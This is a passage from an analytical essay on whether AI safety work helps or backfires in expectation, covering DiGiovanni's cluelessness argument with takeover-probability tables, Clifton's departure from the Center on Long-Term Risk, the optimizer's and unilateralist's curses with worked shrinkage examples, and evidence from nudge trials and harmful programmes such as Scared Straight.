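| Takeover risk rises | +0.5 × 0 | +1 × 0.6 | +0.5 × −0.1 | −2 × 0.5 | **−0.45** |
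| Benevolent humans get all the probability taken from Rogue | −0.2 × 0.1 | +0.2 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | **+0.10** |
| Benevolent humans get only a fifth of it | −0.2 × 0.1 | +0.04 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | +0.16 × −0.2 | **−0.03** |

The top two rows differ only in the value of a future shaped by benevolent humans. The net effect changes sign when that value is 1.42, about twice the 0.7 of the rogue-AI future. At a value of 1, the benevolent future would still be clearly better than the rogue one, but the project would do harm, with a net effect of −0.42. This is because the project moves two points of probability out of Rogue and only one of them into Benevolent. Nearly all the rest goes to Other, which is worth nothing in these rows.

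In the middle rows, a rogue-AI future is worth 0 and Other is worth 0.5. Suppose Benevolent and Malevolent gain the same probability as in the table, and Other makes up any difference. The net effect is then zero when the project lowers the risk of takeover by 0.4 points. If it lowers the risk by only 0.3 points, it does harm, even though it achieves what the researchers wanted. Part of the harm comes from making malevolent humans more likely to gain control, and the rest from making Other less likely.

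The bottom two rows are about where the probability goes when the risk of takeover falls by 0.2 points. If less than 37.5% of those 0.2 points goes to benevolent humans and the rest to Other, the project is harmful on these values.

The project's net effect would be positive whatever the exact numbers if three things were true: the project lowers the risk of takeover, all the probability it removes from takeover goes to benevolent humans, and their future is better than the AI's. DiGiovanni's ranges allow each of these to be false. He says he made up the exact numbers, so the table can't show that his ranges are reasonable. It shows that if they are, little has to go wrong for a project to do harm. The average of the six results, about −0.16, isn't meaningful because he picked the rows to illustrate changes of sign.

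Greaves herself disagrees with DiGiovanni about AI. He quotes a 2021 paper that she wrote with the philosopher William MacAskill. They didn't think a reasonable person's probabilities could be so vague that they included even one probability function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Someone can therefore accept imprecise probabilities, as the two do for the sake of argument, and still consider safety work clearly good. DiGiovanni thinks Greaves and MacAskill greatly underestimate how such efforts could backfire.

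Elias Schmied has similar doubts about the empirical premise. Replying to the 2026 post, he said he mainly disagreed about efforts to promote wisdom, cooperation and altruism, because he doubted that their possible harms could outweigh the intuitive benefits. DiGiovanni has argued that wisdom and knowledge can do harm in the hands of people with different aims, and that technological progress has already made factory farming worse. These dangers are real, but to establish that the range for such work includes negative values, someone would have to show that a reasonable person could think the harms outweigh the benefits on average.

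### What can still guide a choice

DiGiovanni claims only that people can't work out what to do from impartial altruism, or from any other values that give great weight to very distant consequences. He denies that this means nothing matters, because people can still care about honesty, compassion, promises and those close to them. When a commenter compared donating to an animal charity with killing his own family, DiGiovanni replied that the killing was obviously wrong because other moral norms forbid it. But he didn't think it was obvious which option would lead to more welfare across the universe.

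These other values could support safety work too. A researcher might feel that people who build a dangerous technology owe it to everyone else to make it safe, or she might want to protect her children. If she cares mainly about people alive today, she can set aside most questions about what aliens or distant descendants will do. But she still needs to know whether her work makes a catastrophe less likely within the lifetimes of people alive today. DiGiovanni suspects that the arrival of superintelligent AI will be too unfamiliar for anyone to be sure even of that.

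He also thinks the argument matters to people who will keep working on AI risk whatever they conclude. Some may believe they have weighed the consequences and found the work good in expectation. Others may have no idea whether it is, but know of nothing better to do. Both groups might do the same work each day, but he expects people who recognise that they are in the second group to be more open to a better idea.

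### Clifton's departure from the Center on Long-Term Risk

In January 2025 Jesse Clifton announced that he was stepping down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that tries to reduce the risk of suffering on a vast scale. For six years he had thought this was the most important work in the world, but over the previous year or so he had become increasingly convinced that nobody could tell whether such work would reduce or increase total suffering in expectation. He thought the same might well be true of attempts to improve total welfare in general. Given these views, he didn't think he should lead the organisation.

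Clifton planned to help with the handover part-time and spend the rest of his time at the grant-maker Polaris Ventures, leading its animal welfare work and helping with its AI grants. He thought his values as a whole were more likely to favour helping animals than to favour his previous work, but that cluelessness might undermine this conclusion too.

The other members of the conceptual research team, DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, wrote that they took the arguments seriously and accepted that the organisation was probably unaware of many important considerations. They also saw a particular difficulty in trying to prevent outcomes that were already unlikely. They still thought the work should continue, and planned to reconsider its strategy in light of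 these doubts and progress in AI.

Clifton gave up leading work he had believed in for years, so there is little reason to doubt his sincerity. But his change of mind isn't independent support for DiGiovanni's argument, because he helped create it. DiGiovanni credits him with the main points about unimagined possibilities and vague categories, and credits Leskelä with the distinction between choosing the right outcome to aim for and having the intended effect on it. The colleagues who disagreed knew the argument well too, though most of them had jobs that depended on the work being worthwhile.

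## Why chosen projects look better than they are

People can overestimate a project's value even when nobody gains from the error. People consider many projects and pursue the ones that look best. A project can look best because it is good or because someone overestimated it, so the chosen projects are overestimated more often than they are underestimated.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a funder compares three worthless projects. Her estimates of their value are unbiased, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so if she funds that project, it will fall short of her estimate by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

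The curse is weaker when the projects differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen. The average disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, and to 0.07 when they are three units apart. The original paper gave too low a figure, 0.22, for the one-unit case. After a reader spotted a problem, Smith and Winkler traced the error to a mistake in their simulation (*Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, 2007).

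Now suppose the funder has ten projects to choose from. Their true values average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and her estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Both kinds of variation spread the estimates out, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle. The best-looking project therefore has an average estimate of

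1.539 × 2.236 ≈ 3.44

But its true value averages only 0.69. The other 2.75 units, four fifths of the estimate, are luck.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler proposed combining each estimate with what one would have expected before making it, a remedy they described as "disciplined skepticism". Karnofsky recommended the same kind of correction to donors in an essay for GiveWell, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He thought it obvious that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars should rank above one with three reviews averaging 5 stars, and he looked for a formula that would give that result.

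He found one at BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers. It gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three real five-star reviews therefore scored (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or about 3.97. A beer with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88, because the site's average counted for less as real reviews accumulated.

Estimates of a project's value don't come with a number of reviews, so the weights have to come from somewhere else. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's essay. Suppose the true values in a pool of projects follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation τ, and the errors follow one with average 0 and standard deviation σ. A project with estimate E then has a true value that averages

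m + k(E − m), where k = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

k is the share of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences between projects. If k is one fifth, then on average a fifth of any project's estimated lead over the rest is real. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The prior is the description of what one expected beforehand, here the bell curve with average m and standard deviation τ.

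In the example, k is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, which reduces the estimate from 3.44 to 0.2 × 3.44 = 0.69. The funder doesn't need to correct further for having picked the highest estimate, because the formula holds for every project with an estimate of that size, chosen or not.

Shrinkage also lowers the estimated chance that the project helps. Someone who takes an estimate of 3.44 with a standard error of 2 at face value will put that chance at 96%. After the correction, the likely values centre on 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.89, and the chance falls to 78%. The project is still worth funding, and the funder did much better than she would have by picking at random, but she expected five times too much benefit.

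The statistician Andrew Gelman, who published a similar analysis with two colleagues in 2007, makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The curse leads people to expect too much from their choices, though the choices may still be sound. If every estimate is equally uncertain, shrinkage doesn't change how the options rank.

Shrinking the estimates can change how projects rank when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose a security test for existing AI models has an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5, and a plan to influence an international treaty has an estimate of 4 with an error of 2. If both come from the pool described above, the estimates shrink to 1.2 for the test and 0.8 for the plan, so the funder should choose the test. But ambitious projects may also differ more in their true value. If their true values have a standard deviation of 2, the plan's estimate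 shrinks only to 2, and the funder should choose the plan. The funder therefore has to know how much of the spread in estimates for ambitious projects reflects differences in their true value.

### When selection changes the sign

So far we have assumed that the average project in the pool has a value of zero. The table shows what happens if the average is higher or lower and everything else stays the same.

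| Average project in the pool | Best estimate of ten | True value of that project | Chance of helping, at face value | Chance of helping, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4.44 | +1.69 | 99% | 97% |
| 0 | 3.44 | +0.69 | 96% | 78% |
| −1 | 2.44 | −0.31 | 89% | 36% |

The best estimate is 2.75 units too high in every row, but the chosen project does harm on average only in the last row. Selection inflates the apparent benefit whatever the pool is like. It makes a harmful project look beneficial only when the typical project is harmful enough, which in this example means an average effect below −0.69. In such a pool, fewer than one project in four would help.

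Few people are this pessimistic about safety work. If Karnofsky is right that the odds for a typical project are close to even, the average is close to zero, and choosing the highest-rated of ten projects would give the funder a clearly positive expected value, provided her estimates are reasonably informative. If their errors had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 2, choosing this way would gain her only 0.08 units over picking at random. The chosen project would then do harm on average even in a pool where 46% of projects help. For effects over billions of years, the errors may be more than 20 times as large as the real differences between projects.

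Choosing from more projects, or estimating their value more accurately, raises the expected value of the project chosen. With an average of −1 and errors of 2, the project with the highest estimate out of a hundred has an expected true value of +0.12, although its estimate is about 4.5 units too high. With only ten projects, the expected value is −0.31, but cutting the error to 1 raises it to +0.09. A funder who believes the projects are harmful on average can therefore still do good if she searches widely or investigates carefully, but not if she funds the first project with an attractive estimate.

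People who hold the four views of safety work disagree partly about the average of this pool, and DiGiovanni would say no one has grounds for putting a number on it.

### The prior that nobody has

Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called the Bayesian correction "straightforward". A former GiveWell research analyst disagreed in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The analyst, who was in charge of GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his time there, wrote that the correction may work very well for an organisation that has many past estimates and precise measurements of how the same projects turned out. Most donors have neither, and some causes are too new for anyone to have collected the data.

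The correction requires an estimate of how much real effects vary. A company that has run thousands of similar experiments on its website can get this estimate from their results. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a new form of shrinkage at Meta and report that it reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. No one has comparable measurements of how finished safety projects changed the chance of catastrophe.

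Karnofsky recognized that it is hard to know which average to compare a charity with. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of its beers, but it isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with everything people do to help others, and nobody knows the average for any of these groups. The same problem arises with an alignment paper, which could be compared with other alignment papers, with attempts to steer a new technology or with well-meant plans of every kind.

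The assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness can matter a great deal. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, David Barry started from a published figure of about $100 per life saved and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. He calculated that a typical charity would need about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. He suspected that the real disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give to effective charities, was about the size of this spread.

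Correcting for the curse with a wrong prior can also give an estimate the wrong sign. In the last row of the table, the pool's average is −1 and the best estimate is 2.44. A funder who believes the average is 0 will shrink the estimate to 0.49 and conclude that the project has a 71% chance of helping. With the correct average, the project's expected value is −0.31, so she would be funding a project that is harmful in expectation.

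Karnofsky's answer was to use intuition, because he thought his brain drew on far more experience than he could put into a formula. He admitted, though, that "going with one's gut" can be an excuse for believing what one wants. Coverage Critic replied that this was sensible critical thinking but nobody should call it Bayesian, because if Karnofsky had a prior in his head, he could draw it and do the calculation.

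This is a fair criticism of reporting a corrected figure to two decimal places, but a poor reason to go back to the uncorrected one. Taking a rough estimate at face value means setting k to 1. In the formula, that requires either zero error or infinitely spread-out true values, so anyone who does it is also using a prior, and a very strange one. A funder who can't say whether k is 0.1 or 0.5 still knows that it is less than 1, so she should lower any estimate that is well above what she would expect of a typical project.

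The shape of the prior raises a further problem for work that aims to affect the whole future. Karnofsky considered an estimate of X whose error also has a standard deviation of X. With a prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1). An estimate of 10 then shrinks to 0.10, and an estimate of 1,000 to 0.001. Above 1, the larger the estimate, the smaller its corrected value. Karnofsky used this result against the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity must outweigh everything else.

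The philosopher Toby Ord replied to the essay, agreeing that estimates need adjusting but arguing that the bell curve was wrong for such cases. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a true value of 1,000 is practically impossible, so almost no evidence could persuade anyone of it. If a few actions have enormous effects, the prior should have a longer tail, and large estimates should shrink less. People who work on AI safety for the sake of the distant future generally believe that such actions exist. Karnofsky's formula assumes they don't, so it can't settle whether those people are right.

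He also suggested checking whether several unrelated lines of reasoning agree, a test that needs no exact prior. If four independent estimates each have an error of 2, their average has an error of 1, and k rises from 0.2 to 0.5. An average of 3.44 would then shrink to 1.72 instead of 0.69. Coverage Critic likewise recommends using several models and funding projects whose results people can observe. But estimates from four safety researchers who have read the same arguments may give the funder little more information than a single estimate.

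### The unilateralist's curse

Selection can do harm even if nobody compares projects. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who could each take the same action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if she thinks the action would do more good than harm. Only one of them has to act, so whether it happens depends on the judgment of the person most optimistic about it.

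Suppose the action is worth −1 and each person judges it with an error whose standard deviation is 1. One person will mistakenly judge it beneficial if her error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16%. With five people whose errors are independent,

chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵ ≈ 58%

With ten people the chance is 82%. Nobody in this example is selfish or biased, and 84% of the individual judgments are correct.

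One of the paper's historical examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting and a touch of home, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse works in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement. If the action is worth +1 and any of the five can block it, the chance that at least one of them will is again 58%. One example in the paper is the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A group of AI companies that could slow down only by unanimous agreement would have the same problem, so the curse can block a good safety measure as well as let a bad one through.

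Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position act alone less readily than their own judgment suggests. They can pool their evidence, defer to an existing institution or take a vote. In the example above, a majority vote among the five would approve the harmful action only about 3% of the time. Someone who can't consult the others can ask what being the only one in favour would mean. If four people could act, and the true values of such actions average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, each should act only if her estimate is above 1.

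*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, points out that people who reason this way largely escape the curse. Suppose 15 people each have a 75% chance of correctly judging whether a paper would be harmful, and publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a good one. If they all follow their first impression, a harmful paper is almost certain to be published. In the post's equilibrium, each person who likes the paper publishes it only about 15% of the time. By the post's formula, a harmful paper is then published 43% of the time, and a good one is withheld 18% of the time. A majority vote would misjudge either kind of paper less than 2% of the time.

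The curse affects only some decisions in safety work, such as whether a laboratory should publish a method that several others have also found, or whether a company should be the first to release a dangerous type of model. Someone choosing whether to teach a class doesn't face it. The curse is also weaker when people make the same mistakes. If the five people in the example shared a single error, the chance of a harmful action would be 16%, the same as for one person, but a vote could no longer reduce it.

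### Looking for benefits first

Both curses arise even when estimates are unbiased, and real estimates are probably biased as well. People usually propose a project because they have noticed a benefit, so they know of benefits from the start but have to look for the harms. Suppose a project has five benefits and five harms, each worth 2 units. A team that has found all the benefits but only two of the harms when it decides will estimate the project's value at +6, when it is really zero. The considerations nobody has thought of may also be a biased sample.

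Rechecking only disappointing results also makes projects look better than they are. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of a worthless project with a standard error of 2. If her first estimate is positive, she accepts it. If it is negative, she suspects a mistake, starts again and reports the second estimate, whatever it is. Each analysis is honest and unbiased, but she will report a positive value 75% of the time, and her reports will average +0.80.

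Career incentives make this overestimation worse. A researcher who concludes that her field does harm may lose her salary, her friends and the sense that her past work mattered. Some people accept those losses, as Clifton did. But when doubters leave, the people who remain are those who think most highly of the work, so a survey of safety researchers would overstate its value even if everyone answered sincerely. Professional critics of the field are also a selected group, and they probably err in the other direction.

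Shrinkage can't remove a bias that all the estimates share. Suppose each of the funder's ten estimates is 1 unit too high, in addition to its random error. If she shrinks them toward their own average, she will estimate the best project's value at 1.69 when it is really 0.69. She could discover the bias only by comparing past estimates with measured results.

### Biases towards caution

Other biases make people too reluctant to act. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly would turn down a project that could do equal amounts of good or harm unless its chance of doing good was above two thirds. Status quo bias leads people to treat the harm from doing nothing as if it were nobody's responsibility. If a safety team withholds a method that would have prevented an accident, the team may never see the accident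 as a result of its decision.

Fear of blame works in the same direction. People can identify the author of a paper that helped someone build a weapon, but not the many researchers whose unpublished papers might have prevented an attack. This fear is weaker when the harm is hard to trace, as much of the possible harm from safety work is. A company might become a little less careful, for example, or a government might draw the wrong lesson. Researchers may therefore have more reason to expect credit for an apparent success than blame for a side effect.

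These biases can cancel some of the effects of selection. In the pool with an average of −1, a project is worth funding only if its estimate is above 4, so a nervous funder who required an estimate of 4 would make better decisions than a confident one who funded everything above zero. In the pool with an average of +1, even a project with an estimate of −2 is worth funding on average, so the nervous funder would reject projects worth funding.

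History gives some support to the view that caution has been the bigger problem. Bostrom and colleagues admit it isn't clear that following their principle in the past would have made the world better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission as evidence against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues offer two replies. People may remember successful mavericks better than those who did damage, and past societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The second reply suggests that the curse may do more harm today, since scientists now win prizes for originality.

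The evidence that cost-effectiveness estimates are too optimistic comes from people who check them professionally. Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that the more GiveWell examined an estimate, "the more unwarranted optimism we uncover". His observation draws on long experience with real projects, but it doesn't show that the original analysts were biased. GiveWell examined charities because their estimates were high, and the optimizer's curse alone would make such estimates fall under scrutiny.

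Experience seems to help people correct for overestimates when they can see their results. According to *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues found that firms bidding in federal auctions largely avoided the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder overpays because it has overestimated the prize. Firms that overpay find out when they add up their profits. Safety researchers rarely get such feedback, so the auction result gives little reason to think they have learned to correct for their own overestimates.

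No one has measured whether safety researchers act too readily or too reluctantly. Comparisons of predicted and measured benefits in other fields offer some guidance, but they cover only projects that went ahead. Loss aversion and fear of blame may have stopped many good projects, and the estimates for the projects that went ahead could still have been much too high.

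## How predicted benefits compare with measured ones

Some of the clearest comparisons come from "nudge units", government teams that try to change people's behaviour with small, cheap measures such as a simpler letter or a reminder email. They usually test a nudge by sending it to a random group and comparing that group's behaviour with everyone else's. Anyone who predicted the result can then compare their prediction with the measured effect.

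### Nudges in journals and in government

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares 126 randomised trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States with 26 similar trials from academic journals. The nudge units' trials covered 23 million people. One tested an email urging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan, and another tested a postcard asking people to repair their homes. The units had kept a record of every trial they ran, so the failures were not left out.

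The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal studies and by 1.4 points in the government trials. An official who relied on the journals would have expected about six times the benefit measured in the government trials.

Most of the gap comes from which trials get published. The working-paper version, *RCTs to Scale* (2020), reports that the typical journal trial gave each nudge to 484 people, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. In a trial that small, the measured effect must be about 4.4 points to be statistically significant, meaning unlikely to arise by chance alone. If the true effect is 1.4 points, a small trial can reach that threshold only when chance roughly triples the measured effect. The working paper estimates that trials without a significant result were about a tenth as likely to appear in journals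 as trials with one. The published version attributes about 70% of the gap to this selection and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, such as more face-to-face contact in the journal trials.

The government trials show that selection biases results less when estimates are precise. Researchers had written up only 16 of the 126 trials as academic papers, and the supplement to *RCTs to Scale* found signs of selection for significant results. Yet the average effect in those 16 was 0.97 points, slightly below the average for all 126. A large trial can detect an effect of about half a point, so its estimate can be significant without being inflated much by chance. The optimizer's curse is likewise worst when estimates are noisy.

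DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people to predict the average effect in the government trials.

| Forecasters | Median forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Researchers who had never run a field experiment | 5.0 |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 3.5 |
| Nudge-unit staff | 1.95 |
| Everyone | 4.0 |
| **Measured effect** | **1.4** |

The nudge-unit staff came close, but they were not better forecasters in general. They predicted an effect of 3.3 points for the journal trials, where the measured effect was 8.7. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group extrapolated from the trials it knew best.

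### Rossi's iron law

In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987), the sociologist Peter Rossi concluded from evaluations of job training, prison rehabilitation and new teaching methods that one should expect an evaluation of any large social programme to find no effect. He called this the "iron law", and meant that most programmes change nothing, rather than that their harms and benefits cancel out. His "stainless steel law" adds that the better the evaluation, the more likely it is to find no effect. People who join a programme are often the ones who would have improved anyway, and a careless evaluator credits the programme with their progress.

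Rossi listed many exceptions himself and later took back the strong version. In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered* (2003), he said that the laws rested on his impressions of the evaluations he had read, not on data, and that nobody could take them seriously as originally stated. He now knew of many sound evaluations that found worthwhile effects, but still believed that most evaluations found little or no effect.

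Later evidence fits this milder version. The average nudge in the government trials had an effect clearly above zero, but half of the nudges changed behaviour by half a percentage point or less. Jeffrey Liebman writes in *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* (Vital City) that rigorous evaluations of social programmes almost always fail to find meaningful effects.

Evaluated programmes may not be typical, however. Rossi pointed out that nobody had rigorously tested American old-age pensions, because nobody doubted that they raised the incomes of retired people. If officials mainly order evaluations of programmes they doubt, the results will make social programmes as a whole look worse than they are.

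### Predicting the next result

Past trials of a programme are an imperfect guide to the next one. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020), the economist Eva Vivalt gathered 635 evaluations of 20 types of development programme, such as cash grants to poor families. The effects of the same type of programme varied widely between studies. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she allowed for study size.

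In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) later used these data to predict each study's result from the others that had tested the same type of programme and measured the same outcome. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations and the average was 0.170. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, those errors would be about 1.4 and 2.6 points. The average is much higher than the median because some predictions were far off.

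The same paper tested whether AI models could do better. Vivalt gave them the plans for economics experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and did not let them search the web. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers. Predicting that each paper's effects would equal the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082.

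One of Vivalt's benchmarks used the iron law as a forecast by predicting zero every time. Compared with this, using the average of the other papers reduced the mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, by only 13%, while GPT-6 Astra reduced it by 47%. Zero is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about an experiment, but a detailed plan contains much information about the result. Vivalt's test is also better evidence than a model's ability to produce lifelike data, which does not show that the model can predict effects, as stated in the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026).

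Human forecasters have some skill too. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) also found that behavioural scientists overestimated how well behavioural interventions work.

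These findings are a problem for a field that relies on its most confident experts. The nudge-unit staff predicted well because they had seen the results of similar trials, whereas a safety expert may have studied AI for twenty years without ever learning how much a project changed the risk. These findings don't settle whether such forecasting skill can justify a best guess about the far future.

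### When results beat the forecast

Overestimation is common but not universal. DellaVigna and Linos asked for separate forecasts for 14 of the nudges, and people overrated the weak ones and underrated the strongest. On the line that best fits the answers, people expected about 3 points from a nudge whose true effect was 1 point, and 5.7 points from one whose true effect was 8. The pattern is uncertain with so few nudges, but it is what one would expect if forecasters cannot easily tell good nudges from poor ones.

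In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease expert, said he would settle for a Covid-19 vaccine that was 70% to 75% effective. That November, Pfizer and BioNTech reported that theirs was 95% effective, with 8 cases among the vaccinated volunteers and 162 among those who received a placebo.

Lasting benefits can also surprise researchers. Chris Blattman and his colleagues gave therapy, cash or both to men in Liberia at high risk of committing crimes. Ten years later, the men who had received both were about half as likely as untreated men to be involved in robbery and similar activities. Blattman says on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, that he and his colleagues had expected neither this result nor the experts' predictions.

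These cases show why dividing every estimate by three would be a mistake. Halving or discarding every high forecast would also reject the few projects that turn out to be exceptional, and those may provide much of a field's total benefit.

### Two programmes that did harm

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, tested whether a reliable adult friend could keep a boy out of trouble. The organisers matched 506 boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. For about five years, counsellors visited the chosen boys and their families, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent many of the boys to summer camp.

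The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men three decades later and reported in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978) that almost equal numbers in each group had criminal records. But among the men with a record, 78% of those who had received help had committed more than one crime, compared with 67% of the others. The helped men also showed more signs of alcoholism and serious mental illness. Two thirds of them still said the programme had done them good.

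McCord suggested that the boys had come to depend on outside help, or had been disappointed when life fell short of the hopes their counsellors had raised. She and others later blamed the summer camps, where boys may have won one another's approval by boasting about bad behaviour. The harm was concentrated among boys who went to camp more than once. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so chance could explain some of the differences, and a much later follow-up found no significant difference in mortality. The study is stronger evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did severe harm.

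The evidence against Scared Straight is clearer. In the 1970s, prisoners serving long sentences in New Jersey began telling teenagers in brutal detail what prison was like, to frighten them away from crime. A documentary about the scheme won an Academy Award, and many other places copied the scheme. James Finckenauer's *Scared Straight! and the Panacea Phenomenon* (1982) reported a trial of 81 young people. Within six months, 41% of those who had visited the prison had committed a new offence, compared with 11% of those who had not.

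A trial that small could easily exaggerate the damage. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues, in *"Scared Straight" and other juvenile awareness programs* (2013), combined seven trials of this kind and found that the visits raised the odds of a new offence by a factor of about 1.7. If 30% of the teenagers would have reoffended anyway, the visits would raise that to about 42%. Finckenauer thought that some teenagers had felt challenged to prove they were not afraid, or had admired the prisoners, but the trials provide much weaker evidence about the cause of the harm than about the harm itself.

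### Errors of size and errors of sign

An error of size means expecting too much or too little of a project that works, while an error of sign means mistaking harm for benefit. The table shows the share of nudges in the trials with each kind of result, which gives some idea of how often an intervention has the opposite of its intended effect.

| Measured effect | Government (243 nudges) | Journals (74 nudges) |
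|---|---|---|
| Positive and significant | 48% | 54% |
| Positive, not significant | 33% | 38% |
| Negative, not significant | 14% | 8% |
| Negative and significant | 6% | 0% |

In the government trials, 14 nudges had a significant effect in the wrong direction. If no nudge had a real effect, chance alone would produce about six such results among 243, so some of the 14 probably did backfire. One trial with a negative effect tested a new web page meant to attract applicants to a city board. The journals reported no significant negative effects, so someone who read only the journals could have concluded that nudges never backfire. Small harms are hard to detect in small trials, but selective publication may also have hidden some failures.

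Predictions were wrong about the size of an effect far more often than about its direction. The median forecast for the government trials was nearly three times the measured effect. Of the 130 nudges with a significant effect, 116 (89%) worked in the intended direction. Rossi knew of only a few evaluations that had found effects in the wrong direction, and Vivalt found relatively few negative results. This evidence supports Christiano's view that having no effect is usually a bigger concern than doing harm.

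An 89% chance is much better than the near-even odds Karnofsky gives safety work, but it covers only the outcome each nudge was meant to change. If a letter persuades a family to pay its sewer bill, that counts as a success in the trial, even if the family then falls behind on rent. Karnofsky's doubts are mostly about such side effects, and over a far longer period.

A trial can measure side effects, but only those that researchers think to record in advance. Rossi described experiments in which the American government paid poor families a regular income. Nobody doubted that the payments would raise the families' incomes, so the main purpose was to find out whether people would work less and whether more couples would divorce.

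People probably overestimate the size of safety work's benefits too, because estimates of a project's effect on catastrophic risk are much noisier than estimates of how many people will answer a letter. The low rate of backfiring is a weaker guide to safety work, because AI companies might release a new safety method as a product or start racing each other, and people who receive reminders don't respond in comparable ways.

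### What safety work cannot measure

If the instruction-following method described earlier cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1% per release, researchers would need about 2,300 releases with the method and 2,300 without it, all of otherwise similar models, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A company would have changed its models, customers and safety rules many times before it reached that number. Researchers could not run repeated trials at all for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

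AI safety work has no comparison group either. A nudge unit can withhold a letter from half a city, but once a safety team publishes its method, every company can read it, and nobody can observe the same industry without it. People also disagree about what to measure. Both sides of a dispute about sewer bills can agree on whether someone has paid, but if a test shows that a model obeys more reliably, people who fear that a small group will use obedient AI to seize power may see that as bad news.

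Even in economics, it is hard to write predictions that can later be checked against results. Vivalt used AI models to draw 14,103 forecasting questions from the plans of 39 papers, but could match only 38% of the questions to a reported result. Her forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. AI safety projects rarely have a plan that specifies the outcome, the people affected and when the outcome will be measured.

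Some parts of safety work can be tested. For example, a training fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare the careers of those it admitted with those it didn't five years later. That would show whether the fellowship leads people into safety jobs, but not whether their work makes AI safer.

In *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, Luc Brinkman and his co-author call a project a "hidden failure" if it does no good, or does harm, without the people behind it realising. Such a project may still have users, funding and citations. They treat impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. A team can easily see whether anyone has adopted its work, but it may never learn whether the work is effective. If the work is harmful, wider adoption increases the harm. Scared Straight was admired and imitated for years, and without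 the randomised trials, people could have taken its popularity as proof that it worked.

Brinkman and his co-author attribute failure to working on the wrong problem, choosing the wrong solution or executing it poorly. Rossi similarly blamed misunderstanding the problem, a faulty programme or poor delivery. But Rossi was explaining failures that evaluators had already found, whereas a safety organisation whose failure is hidden can keep operating for as long as its funders believe in it.

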